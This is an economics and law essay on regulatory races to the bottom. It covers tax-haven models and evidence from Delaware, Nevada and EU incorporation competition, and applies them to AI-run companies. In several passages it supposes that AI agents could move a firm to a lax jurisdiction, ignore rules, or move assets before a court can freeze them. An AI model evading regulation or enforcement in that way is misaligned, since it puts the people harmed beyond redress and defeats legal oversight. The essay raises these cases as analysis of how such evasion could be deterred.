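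Suppose a clinic would give residents benefits worth 1.1 for each unit spent. A government acting alone won't build it, because each unit costs 1.25. If all jurisdictions raised their taxes together, capital would have nowhere better to go, so the tax base wouldn't shrink and each unit would cost only 1. Every jurisdiction would then be better off with the clinic. Acting separately therefore leaves them worse off than acting jointly, which is the third test of a race to the bottom.

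The result depends on which taxes governments can use. If they could use the head tax freely, they would not tax capital and would provide the right amount of services. Governments can also act jointly without loss only because the total amount of capital is fixed. Zodrow and Mieszkowski found an exception for services that help businesses, such as roads. Spending on these usually falls too as governments rely more on the capital tax, but it can rise under some conditions, which they regard as a curiosity.

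The model also assumes that governments spend well. If a government wastes a third of its budget, or has a rule that protects an incumbent firm from competitors, the same competitive pressure could benefit its residents. Much of the disagreement about races to the bottom is about how far to trust governments that face no competition.

### Why small countries undercut large ones

The jurisdictions in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model are identical, but most real tax havens are very small. In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) modeled two countries of different sizes and found that the size difference makes tax competition more harmful to both. In *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, Hebous and Keen (2022) adapted this model to companies that shift profits on paper to a lower-tax country.

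In a simple case of the model, both governments care only about revenue. Companies in the large country earn 100 and companies in the small one earn 25. Shifting the first bit of profit costs almost nothing, and the cost rises steadily to 24 cents per dollar for the last bit. If the tax gap is 6 percentage points, a company shifts profit until the cost reaches 6 cents per dollar, which happens when it has shifted a quarter of its profit.

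Suppose both countries start at 18%. If the small country cuts its rate to 17%, it collects less on its own tax base of 25 but attracts about 4 from abroad, so its revenue rises from 4.5 to about 5. If the large country makes the same cut instead, it collects less on its base of 100 and attracts only about 1, so its revenue falls from 18 to about 17.2. The small country gains because it attracts a lot relative to its own base. With these numbers, neither government can raise more revenue by changing only its own rate once the small country charges 12% and the large one 18%.

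The table shows what happens to revenue under two kinds of agreement.

| | Small country's rate | Large country's rate | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12% | 18% | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Same rate for both | 15% | 15% | 3.8 | 15.0 |
| Minimum rate of 15% | 15% | 19.5% | 6.6 | 15.8 |

A common tax rate hurts the small country because it can no longer attract foreign companies with a lower rate. A minimum rate still lets it charge less than the large country. Because the minimum limits undercutting, the large country raises its own rate, and the small country then collects more tax on nearly as much profit. Kanbur and Keen found that both countries gain from any minimum between the two original rates.

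#### When a minimum fails

The small, low-tax country gains from a minimum tax only if the large country responds by raising its own rate, which most studies of actual tax rates suggest it would. Hebous and Keen calculate that a small country with an initial rate of 12.5% would gain from any minimum up to 25% if the large country's government valued only revenue. The limit falls to 16.7% if that government also gives full weight to what its companies save by shifting profits. But if either country sets its rate before the other, even a minimum slightly above the small country's original rate makes the small country worse off.

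Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Han (2013), in *Who benefits from partial tax coordination*, let countries compete by building infrastructure as well as by cutting taxes, and found that a minimum rate could hurt both high-tax and low-tax members. Yasar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, found that when pre-tax prices differ between countries, a minimum rate could reduce a country's revenue and a common rate could help the small country. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (2024) distinguishes small countries with real factories and offices from pure havens, which a minimum rate hurts because they depend on profits shifted there on paper.

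A country that has agreed to a minimum tax rate may also be tempted to cheat, and Hebous and Keen show that the temptation grows as the minimum rises. The temptation largely disappears if a company's home country can collect the difference, because a haven that undercuts the minimum then loses revenue without attracting companies. An agreement on AI rules would need an equivalent. For example, if a haven does not require an AI agent to be tested, the customer's country could require the test before the agent sells anything there.

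### What havens do to everyone else

The small country in these models taxes its own companies as well as foreign ones, whereas a pure haven mostly sells services to outsiders. *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2009) models havens that sell companies help in hiding income from their home governments. In the model, havens harm other countries because companies spend money on hiding income and governments spend money on finding it, which produces nothing useful. Havens also make capital harder to tax, so governments set tax rates even lower than ordinary competition would push them.

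Some economists had argued that havens do good because governments would like to tax mobile companies more lightly than immobile ones, but politics or law prevents it, and havens let mobile companies pay less anyway. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, governments can tax mobile capital and immobile labour at different rates, so a government that wants a lower tax on capital can set one without anyone paying a haven. They accept that if all income had to be taxed at the same rate, closing every haven might do more harm than good. Similarly, an AI haven would be most useful where a large country had a rule that it knew was too strict for some businesses but couldn't change.

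The model also explains why havens are small. A country that becomes a haven gives up a sensible tax system, and the total cost of that grows with its population. Its income from selling secrecy doesn't, because that income comes from its power to make its own laws, and a small state has as much of that power as a large one. According to the 2006 working version, the 35 havens on a list published in 2000 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had an average population of 284,000 and together held 0.15% of the world's people.

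### Why the last haven is the most expensive to close

Closing some havens reduces the supply of secrecy and raises its price, so the remaining havens earn more. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, model how this affects a large country that wants to pay havens to close. They assume that some investors will use only one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or legal system, while others go wherever the fee is lowest.

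Suppose that investors own 1,000 of capital, which the large country taxes at 10%. Of this, 700 always stays in the large country, 100 always goes to haven A, 50 always goes to haven B, and the remaining 150 goes to whichever haven charges less. Competition limits A's expected income to 10 and B's to 8, according to the formulas in the 2010 working version. The large country can therefore close both havens for a total of 18 if it offers to pay them on condition that both accept.

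Paying A to close first costs the large country 10. B can then charge the full 10% on its own 50 and on the 150 that could previously go to either haven, so it earns 20 and won't close for less. The total is 30. Paying B first costs even more, at 8 + 25 = 33. If each unit of tax revenue is worth 1.4 to the large country, closing both havens is worth about 21 to it. It would therefore accept the joint deal but refuse to pay the havens one at a time, in either order.

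Both papers find that closing only some havens benefits those that remain, and both favour dealing with the largest first, but they disagree about whether partial closure helps anyone else. Slemrod and Wilson say it usually does, because a higher price for secrecy discourages companies from using it. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, mobile capital leaves whenever the haven's fee is no higher than the tax at home, so a higher fee deters nobody and only moves wealth from investors to the haven. For AI-run companies, the answer would depend on how many would stay at home if havens charged more.

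### An agent business chooses its law

The same reasoning applies to a single business. Suppose an AI-run company earns a profit of 30 before compliance costs. Complying with a large country's rule costs 12, complying with a haven's rule costs 2, and moving costs 3. The outcome depends on the connecting factor.

| | Large country's rule follows registration | Large country's rule follows customers |
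|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 − 12 = 18 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Register in the haven | 30 − 2 − 3 = 25 | 30 − 12 − 2 − 3 = 13 |
| Effect of moving | Gains 7 | Loses 5 |

If the rule applies to businesses registered in the large country, that country can keep the business only by cutting the cost of its rule to 5, which is the haven's 2 plus the 3 it costs to move. If the rule applies to any business with customers in the large country, a business that moves must still comply with it, and the haven's rule is an extra expense.

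The business could instead stop serving the large country's customers. That saves 12 out of a profit of 30, so it makes sense only if the market yields less than 40% of the profit. (If leaving the market also meant moving to the haven, the business would save only 7, and the threshold would fall to about 23%.) A market-access rule therefore works better for a country with many customers, since sellers might just leave a small one.

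The remaining option is to keep selling and ignore the rule. This saves the business 12 but risks a penalty of 40, so the chance of being caught must reach 12/40, or 30%, to deter it. This assumes that the business can pay. If it has only 20 in assets that a court can reach, the chance must reach 60%, and if it has less than 12, even certain detection would not deter it. A minimum-capital requirement like the one in Delaware's draft would help here.

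### What AI agents change in the models

AI agents would make it cheaper for firms to move. If the cost of moving in the example fell from 3 to 0.5, the firm's gain from registering in the haven would rise from 7 to 9.5, and the most expensive rule the large country could keep without the firm leaving would fall from 5 to 2.5. But if the large country's rule applied to any firm serving customers there, the firm would lose 2.5 by moving. Even if moving cost nothing, it would lose 2, the cost of complying with the haven's own rule.

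In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's formula, e rises as movement becomes cheaper. An increase in e from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the cost of a unit of revenue from 1.25 to 2. In Hebous and Keen's model, if shifting profits became half as expensive, the two countries in the earlier example would charge 6% and 9% instead of 12% and 18%. Companies would still shift a quarter of their profits, because the rate cuts would cancel the added incentive to shift. Cheaper movement could therefore cause a race to the bottom without more companies moving, so counting moves alone would not reveal it.

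Speed mainly affects enforcement. If an agent can move its money before a court freezes it, deterrence depends on the chance of both catching the business and making it pay. In the example, the required chance of detection would rise from 30% to 60% if the agent escaped with its money half the time.

Agents could also run many more companies, and those companies might not favor any particular haven. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, that would make havens compete harder. If all 300 units of mobile capital went to the cheapest haven, fees would fall to zero while both havens were open, and an offer made to both at once could close them for almost nothing. Closing them one at a time would still cost 30, all of it paid to the last haven to close.

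Tiebout's model assumes that people know what every jurisdiction offers and can leave at will. AI agents would come closer to this than any human. The model also assumes that one jurisdiction's choices don't affect people elsewhere, and AI agents do nothing to make that true. They also don't change where customers live, how much a large market is worth, or why small states have the most to gain from becoming havens.

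### Models of AI regulation

These conclusions come from tax models because the most relevant formal models of AI regulation leave out relocation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators who decide whether to pay for enforcement. All three groups copy whatever strategy is doing well. In the basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, because they are funded when people use AI whether or not they enforced anything. Rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers can help, as can letting users see a regulator's record before they decide whom to trust.

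A developer in this model cannot choose its regulator. A follow-up in which language models play the roles, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulators to future work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has one regulator, which sets minimum safety investments for two companies that cannot relocate. One company builds a general technology and the other specialises in applying it. Weak minimums can backfire, while well-targeted ones can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

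If Alalawi and colleagues' model allowed relocation, developers could be drawn to either strict or lax regulators. If users couldn't tell the two apart, developers would have an incentive to move to a lax one. If users could, and refused to use products from places with poor records, the model's payoffs would favour moving to a strict regulator as long as sales were worth more than the cost of safety. Users would then need to know which regulator oversees the agent they are dealing with.

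## Company-value studies of competition for incorporations

American states have competed to register companies since the late nineteenth century, which provides a long record for testing the models. Since the 1980s, researchers have used share prices to study whether investors gain or lose from this competition. Their results apply only partly to AI-run companies, because such companies seem most likely to harm people other than shareholders.

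### Cary, Winter and Romano

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by offering their managers lax corporate law. Kobayashi and Ribstein, in *Nevada and the Market for Corporate Law*, trace this worry to Berle and Means, who had presented evidence that shareholders were too dispersed to control the companies they owned. If managers control a company, they effectively choose its law. Cary wanted federal minimum standards to take that choice away from them.

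Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the price of shares. If a share would pay $10 a year and investors want a 10% return, they will pay $100 for it. If a state's law lets managers divert $1 of the $10, investors will pay only $90. A founder who incorporates there raises 10% less money. The lower share price also makes it cheaper for a rival to buy the company and dismiss the managers. Roberta Romano later built on this argument and defended competition between states as the great strength of American company law.

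Both sides accepted that companies could move and that states wanted their business. They disagreed about the third test of a race to the bottom, which is whether competition produces a worse result than joint action would. Both judged the result by how shareholders fared.

### How to measure the value of a law

An event study begins with a date on which investors learned something. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market and compare that with what it actually did:

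abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises only 0.2% on the day of the news despite a 1% market rise, its abnormal return is −1%. This measures the effect of the news only if investors hadn't expected it and nothing else happened to the company that day. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, which follows recent moves between states, originally linked a 37% fall in the shares of Sonoma Pharmaceuticals to the company's plan to reincorporate. It later corrected this because Sonoma had announced a heavily discounted share offering the same day.

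The other common measure is Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. A company with a market value of $150 million and assets that would cost $100 million to replace has a Q of 1.5. If companies incorporated in one state have a higher Q than similar companies incorporated in another, investors may be paying more because the first state's law is better. Q also rises with other things investors like, such as a promising drug or a strong brand, so the comparison depends on how similar the companies are.

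In an influential 1985 event study, Romano found that share prices tended to rise when companies reincorporated. This is hard to reconcile with Cary's view, since shareholders should not welcome a move that lets managers take advantage of them. But companies often reincorporate as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been responding to that plan.

### The Delaware premium

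Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) used Tobin's Q and found that Delaware companies were worth significantly more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. The result held after controlling for size, profitability, industry, managers' shareholdings and other factors. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids and be acquired. *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018) recounts that Daines concluded Delaware's law raised value, particularly through its treatment of hostile takeovers.

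*The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2004) refined the method and found that small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere between 1991 and 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. An earlier draft put the premium at 2–3% in the first period and offered two possible reasons for the decline. Delaware's courts may have made its law more like other states' by strengthening managers' power to refuse a takeover, or the spread of share-based pay may have made the law matter less.

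*Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) even found the opposite relationship. Companies incorporated in their home state had a lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, than companies incorporated in Delaware or any other state outside their own. According to the paper, investors' preference for local companies might explain part of the difference.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell argued in 2002 that company-value studies could not settle the debate. If companies incorporated in Delaware are worth more than those incorporated in Ohio, that shows at most that Delaware's law is better than Ohio's. Competition could still have made both states' law worse than a national standard would have been. No company's shares trade under such a standard, so these studies cannot measure the difference directly.

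### Selection and the Nevada studies

Comparisons between states are also subject to selection bias, because the traits that lead a company to incorporate in a state may also affect its value. Eldar and Magnolfi (2025), in *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, found that companies going public were more likely to choose Delaware if they expected large institutional investors, such as pension funds, to own much of their stock. If those investors also pick better companies, Delaware companies would be worth more even if Delaware law had no effect on their value.

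Nevada is the second most popular state for companies incorporating away from home. Its law demands less of directors than Delaware's does, and Barzuza (2012) lists the extraction of private benefits among the reasons a company might choose it. In *What Happens in Nevada?*, Barzuza and Smith (2014) found that Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely to publish results that they later had to restate, or correct. The gap remained for serious cases alone, such as restatements that raised suspicions of fraud, and in comparisons with similar Delaware companies.

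Barzuza and Smith found more evidence that careless companies seek out lax law than that lax law makes companies careless. The companies most responsible for the gap had gone public between 1988 and 2003, after Nevada had sharply reduced directors' liability. There was also some evidence that companies moving to Nevada from other states were prone to restatements before they moved, although few had moved.

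To test whether the law itself causes bad accounting, they used the location of a company's headquarters to predict whether it would incorporate in Nevada. This assumes that location affects accounting only by making Nevada a more convenient choice. The results suggested that the law had some effect, but they were statistically significant in at least one version of the test, not in all. They found no discernible effect on Tobin's Q.

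#### The 2001 liability law

Studying a change in the law that applies to companies already incorporated in the state avoids much of this difficulty. In 2001 Nevada exempted directors and officers from liability by default, except for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021) notes that the change came quickly and needed no shareholder approval, so companies did not select themselves into it. Researchers can therefore use a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Nevada companies' value with the change for companies elsewhere over the same years. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups.

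Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, took this approach and found that the law lowered company value, especially where investors already had little protection. Operating performance worsened, chief executives' pay became less sensitive to results, and restatements caused by errors increased. But Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, found that the same law had no significant effect on Tobin's Q. The paper also cites a study by Kate Litvak in which Nevada companies had a higher Q than companies elsewhere, including Delaware. One possible reason is that small, fragile companies gain more from lower legal costs and fewer lawsuits than they lose from weaker investor protection.

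#### The 2017 law

Nevada courts continued to borrow Delaware's legal principles until 2017, when legislators told them to stop. The new law also stated that directors need not put shareholders first. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, compared 151 Nevada companies with 3,041 others over the two years before and the two years after the change, excluding companies that moved into or out of Nevada. The Nevada companies' Tobin's Q fell by 4.2% relative to the others. The fall was much larger at large companies, but small companies also lost value, which counts against the idea that lax law suits them.

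The event study by Bennett and colleagues is less convincing. Nevada shares had abnormal returns of between −1.2% and −1.6% in the two trading days after the law took effect on 1 October 2017. But the governor had signed the bill in June, so investors had known about it for more than three months. The first of those trading days also followed the night of the mass shooting in Las Vegas, which could have depressed the shares of casino companies registered in Nevada. The fall in Tobin's Q is harder to dismiss, since it persisted when they left out gaming companies and companies incorporated in the state of their headquarters. Still, every company affected by the law was registered in Nevada, so anything else that happened to Nevada companies after 2017 could be mistaken for the law's effect.

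### Delaware's 2025 amendments

*Nevada v. Delaware* (2026) revives Cary's warning, but with Nevada now driving the competition. In early 2025, after several prominent companies had left or threatened to leave, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) examines how investors responded. It compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, around the first trading day after the announcement.

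Delaware companies underperformed by 1.4%, or about $700 billion in total. The pattern of losses fits the theory that investors feared self-dealing:

- Companies in which the largest shareholder or shareholders held more than 15% of the votes did 1.5% worse than other Delaware companies.
- Companies with two classes of shares, which give insiders extra votes, did 2.3% worse than those with one.

A few months earlier, Delaware's Supreme Court had reaffirmed the stricter rule that the amendments later replaced. Khoo and Tallarita found little or no reaction to that ruling, which suggests that investors had not thought the old rule was costing them much. (They may also have expected the ruling.)

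Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff (2025), in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, found no difference in returns between Delaware companies and others from the bill's introduction on 17 February to its signing on 26 March. They looked only at the S&P 500. They also found nothing unusual about companies with two classes of shares. They concede that the analysis lacks the usual controls, such as size and industry. Ordinary share movements over more than five weeks could easily hide an effect of 1.4%, so Khoo and Tallarita's study deserves more weight, although it depends heavily on one date.

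The meaning of the fall is also disputed. Pacces (2026), in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, notes that some of the losses later reversed and suggests that investors were partly reacting to uncertainty about how courts would apply the new rules. Pacces also argues that new companies would have avoided Delaware if the amendments had badly weakened investor protection, yet new incorporations there rose in 2025. This is weak evidence, as Pacces partly acknowledges, because founders may have had no more investor-friendly state to choose.

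For the companies that left, Reincorporation Tracker found no significant average reaction either when they announced the move or when the outcome was known. The p-values were 0.60 and 0.82, so chance alone would often produce differences as large as these. With so few moves, the analysis could have missed a modest gain or loss. The companies that moved were also unusual, since *The State of US Reincorporations* found that reincorporation in the 2025 season was generally limited to companies with significant or controlling shareholders and other special circumstances.

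### Harm to investors and harm to outsiders

All these studies treat a law as good if it makes companies worth more to their investors. This standard is sensible for rules about how a board treats shareholders, but it can give the wrong answer when a company harms people who have no stake in it.

Suppose a company worth $500 million moves to a state whose law lets it drop a safety check. It saves $10 million, and the missing check causes $30 million of harm to strangers. If none of them can recover anything, the company's value rises by $10 million, or 2%, and an event study counts the move as a success. Society as a whole is $20 million worse off. If the strangers can recover a share s of their losses, the company's value changes by

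$10 million − s × $30 million.

The share price falls only if outsiders can recover more than a third of their losses from the company. Full recovery would cost investors a net $20 million, or 4% of the company's value. Share prices therefore reflect harm to outsiders only to the extent that lawsuits, fines or lost customers make the company pay for it. Limited liability reduces this further by capping what shareholders can lose.

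Few of the studies look beyond shareholders. One exception, by Bennett and colleagues, found that the spread Nevada companies paid on bank loans rose by 6.4% after the 2017 law. Ratings of the companies' environmental performance fell by 6.0%, and ratings of their social performance, which covers the treatment of employees, customers and communities, fell by 16.2%. In this case both investors and others seem to have been worse off. But lenders can protect themselves by charging more, and ratings are a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The result also provides little evidence about laws that enrich investors while harming everyone else.

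#### How far Delaware's record applies to AI-run companies

Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his conclusion is fairly narrow, because the internal affairs doctrine doesn't cover matters such as dangerous products. States competed for incorporations while outsiders got most of their protection from laws that a company could not escape by registering elsewhere. Delaware's record is therefore no evidence that states would compete well over product safety or fraud.

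This evidence is most relevant to an AI-run company that sells shares to the public. Its investors would want to know who can replace the agent, what records they can inspect and what happens if the agent favours its developer. Under Winter's argument, investors could pay less for the shares if a state's rules on these points were poor.

Many AI-run companies would have no such investors. Delaware's draft requires exactly one member, and Bayern's version has none. A sole owner who picks a lax law doesn't have to persuade other shareholders to accept it. Some market discipline would remain, because banks and suppliers could still refuse to deal with the company or demand better terms. But a person whose savings an agent steals never had the chance to negotiate.

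AI agents could also make share prices less informative about the law. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff note that if companies can switch states cheaply, their share prices will not reflect where they are incorporated, since any of them could soon move. Agents that made switching almost free would shrink the differences in value between companies in different states, however good or bad the states' laws were. Researchers would instead have to count injuries, frauds and unpaid court judgments to find out whether competition was hurting outsiders.

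## Registration data on which companies move and which governments compete

Share-price studies mostly address whether competition for incorporations leaves investors worse off. Registration records are more useful for judging whether companies move because of the rules and whether governments loosen the rules in response, which are the first two tests of a race to the bottom. In the United States and Europe, few established companies have moved, and most governments have made little effort to attract them. But Delaware, which has a lot of revenue at stake, changed its law within about a year of its first prominent departures.

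### Why companies stay in their home state

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, found that the location of an American company's headquarters strongly affects where it incorporates, even though it can choose any state without changing how states tax or regulate its operations. Of the 6,530 publicly traded companies outside finance that they examined as of the end of 1999, about a third had incorporated in their home state. Of the 4,393 that had incorporated elsewhere, 3,744 chose Delaware and 172 chose Nevada, the second most common choice. Only 273 of the 1,254 companies headquartered in California had incorporated there, as had just 10 companies from other states.

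Bebchuk and Cohen found some support for three explanations of why companies stay in their home state. Incorporating elsewhere costs money, which matters more to small companies. Local lawyers may steer clients towards local law because they would otherwise have to share the work. A large employer in a small state may also hope for favourable treatment from judges and officials, and large companies were more likely to stay if their home state was small. The data didn't support a fourth explanation, that many states have copied the same model statute, so companies have little to gain by leaving.

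States also kept more companies if they had takeover statutes, which help managers resist unwanted buyers. Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that a state with none of the standard statutes would keep 23% of its local companies, and that adopting all of them would raise this to about 49%. Many legal scholars think these statutes harm shareholders. If so, the market was rewarding states for protecting managers at shareholders' expense, as William Cary had feared.

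The weakness of this finding is that it compares states at a single date. Influential local companies that were never going to leave a state might have lobbied it for takeover statutes, which would then appear to have kept them there. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, instead followed companies from 1995 to 2013. When they repeated the earlier analysis with a control for each state's lasting characteristics, the relationship reversed, and takeover statutes were associated with states keeping fewer companies.

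### What companies want from state law

Eldar and Magnolfi treat company law as a product with features, as an economist might treat a car. Each state has a certain number of takeover statutes and a certain level of protection for directors and officers against lawsuits. A company's taste for these features depends on its size and on who owns its shares. The model adds a fixed amount for everything else about a state, such as its courts, and combines these into a score δ for each state. If a company chose afresh, its chance of picking state j would be

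P(j) = exp(δ of state j) ÷ the sum of exp(δ) over all 51 jurisdictions.

Companies rarely choose afresh, because they would have to pay lawyers to compare the options. Let π be the chance that a company reconsiders in a given year. Its chance of moving to another state k that year is then

π × P(k).

For example, suppose a company would have a 40% chance of choosing Nevada if it were starting again, but reconsiders only once in 50 years on average. Its chance of moving to Nevada in any one year is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Anyone who only counted moves would conclude that it was indifferent to Nevada's law. The model's estimates therefore depend mostly on companies that have just gone public, when lawyers ask them where to incorporate anyway, and on the few that later switch. The Eldar and Magnolfi working paper reports only 602 switches in nearly 90,000 yearly observations, and 399 of them were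 to Delaware.

The average company disliked both takeover statutes and liability protection for officers, and large companies with many institutional investors disliked them most. According to the working paper, adopting stronger takeover protections would lose Delaware about 11% of its market share and $35–70 million a year in franchise tax, the annual charge for being a Delaware corporation. Small companies with few institutional investors favored both, and they account for most of Nevada's growth from 2.3% of incorporations in 1995 to 10.4% in 2013. The average Nevada company had $360 million in assets, compared with about $2 billion in Delaware.

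This is better evidence than a single year's comparison, and it favours Ralph Winter's side of the old debate, at least for large companies. But the model assumes that the quality of a state's courts never changes, so it can't predict what companies will do if they lose confidence in Delaware's judges, as several said they had in 2024.

### Which states try to attract companies

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) argue that for a long time almost no state took significant steps to attract incorporations, and that only Delaware stood to gain much tax revenue or legal business from them. They attribute this to barriers to entry and local politics. A state entering the market would have to pay for specialist courts and wait years for a useful body of precedent, with no assurance that companies would come.

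Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argued the same year that Delaware therefore had considerable market power. A seller with no serious rival can charge more and worry less about its product, so competition does less to worsen or improve Delaware's law than Cary or Winter assumed. Michal Barzuza (2012) described Nevada, with its light liability rules, as an exception that doesn't compete for the same customers. Eldar and Magnolfi found results that fit this account, and they doubt that Nevada puts much pressure on Delaware, which gets most of its revenue from larger companies.

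Mark Roe (2003) argued that the main constraint on Delaware is Congress, which can override state company law and has taken over parts of it after scandals, for example through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Knowing this, Delaware's legislators and judges have reason to avoid rules that would provoke Congress, even if companies want them. The thesis is hard to test because, if the threat of federal action works, Congress doesn't need to act. If Roe is right, Delaware's record is a poor guide to competition between countries. No single legislature can override the laws of Delaware, the Cayman Islands and Argentina, so any common limit on what they offer AI-run companies would have to come from an agreement.

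### Europe after *Centros*

European founders had much less choice until the European Court of Justice intervened. In *Überseering* (2002), which followed *Centros*, the court required Germany to recognise a Dutch company that German courts considered to have moved its real seat to Germany. In *Inspire Art* (2003), it rejected a law that applied Dutch minimum-capital rules to companies that were foreign only on paper. A founder in Munich could now run a local business through a British company, which needed almost no capital, and avoid the €25,000 that German law required.

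Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner (2008) counted tens of thousands of British companies formed by founders elsewhere in the European Union, and linked these registrations mainly to minimum capital requirements and set-up costs in the founders' home countries. Several governments then cut their minimum capital requirements. In 2008 Germany introduced a form of private company that can start with only €1 of capital, but must set aside a quarter of its annual profit until it has built up the usual €25,000.

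This seems to satisfy both of the first two tests, although the timing complicates it. Wolf-Georg Ringe (2013) found that the flow to Britain had declined, and that the decline among German founders began before the German reform, so cheaper German companies can't be the whole explanation. Some founders may have discovered that a British company meant filing accounts in two countries.

Britain also had little to gain from these companies, since it had no equivalent of Delaware's franchise tax. Its rules were cheap to comply with mainly because it had written them for its own small businesses. A country can thus put pressure on its neighbours' rules without trying to compete. The same could happen with AI-run companies if a country with no interest in attracting them never required companies to have a human director.

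The harm is harder to find. A company could spend its €25,000 on ordinary business expenses soon after registering, so the old rule gave creditors only modest protection. European governments may have dropped a rule that wasn't worth much, in which case the third test fails. (The capital requirement in Delaware's draft for AI-run companies is more demanding because the company has to keep the money.)

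Since the United Kingdom left the EU, EU law no longer obliges member states to recognise a British company that is run from their own territory.

### Departures from Delaware since 2024

In early 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling, but by then other companies had followed Tesla.

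Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts public companies worth at least $250 million. Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 of them left Delaware and five arrived. The United States has 3,579 listed companies of that size, so the leavers make up less than 1%, but some were very large:

| Company | Left Delaware | New state | Value when it moved | Largest shareholder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
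| Tesla | June 2024 | Texas | $582 billion | 22% |
| Dell Technologies | June 2026 | Texas | $258 billion | 78% |
| Coinbase | December 2025 | Texas | $68 billion | 49% |
| Roblox | May 2025 | Nevada | $59 billion | 61% |
| Trade Desk | November 2024 | Nevada | $58 billion | 49% |

Foley & Lardner, a law firm, found that the substantial majority of companies proposing to leave between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies with a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. The movement appears to be spreading to companies without a controlling shareholder. FirstCash and ArcBest, which left for Texas in mid-2026, had no shareholder with more than 15% of the votes.

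Texas has replaced Nevada as the favourite destination among larger companies. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2025) reports that 13 of the 18 companies that proposed leaving Delaware in 2025 wanted to go to Nevada and two to Texas. In the first half of 2026, seven of the twelve departures that Analysis Group recorded were to Texas. ExxonMobil also moved to Texas. It had held a charter since 1882 in New Jersey, the state that won the race Brandeis described.

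Delaware's share of companies going public fell to just under 62% in 2025, from more than 80% in each of the three previous years, according to *DExit* (2026). Nevada's share was nearly 17%. Analysis Group, which leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, puts Delaware's share at 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The gap between the two counts for 2025 is consistent with Nevada appealing mainly to small companies. Weighted by value, however, Delaware's share in early 2026 was only 7%, because SpaceX went public as a Texas company worth $1.77 trillion.

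#### Lax rules, lower taxes or better courts

Companies can also leave Delaware to save money rather than to find laxer law. In the abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), the law professors Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman point to the franchise tax, which a company pays every year for as long as it exists. Discounted at 8%, a payment of $200,000 a year is equivalent to $2.5 million today, which could easily exceed the cost of moving. The incentive is stronger for companies that operate in Texas, because they owe Texas franchise tax wherever they incorporate and must pay Delaware's as well if they are incorporated there.

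Still, the reason companies gave most often for reincorporating in the later part of 2025 was the general legal environment, and 38% cited the risk of litigation, according to *The State of US Reincorporations*. They gave these reasons in documents meant to persuade shareholders, and "litigation risk" may refer to either frivolous lawsuits or justified ones.

### Rival statutes and Senate Bill 21

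Kahan and Kamar's description of states as indifferent no longer fits Texas and Nevada. Texas created a business court in 2023. In 2025 it wrote into statute the principle that judges should defer to directors' business decisions, and it let companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they can sue. Nolledo and colleagues report that Nevada also amended its law in 2025 to compete for incorporations.

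Delaware responded by passing Senate Bill 21 in March 2025. Before the change, a court could examine whether a controlling shareholder's deal with the company was entirely fair in both price and process. A 2024 decision involving Match Group had extended that scrutiny to more kinds of deal. The new law creates a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects a deal from such a challenge. Most deals now qualify if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them, but a deal to take the company private needs both approvals.

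The law also narrows the records that shareholders can demand and makes it harder to classify someone as a controlling shareholder. Analysis Group gives the threshold as one-third of the votes. The Court of Chancery had treated Musk as controlling Tesla in the pay negotiations when he held about 22%.

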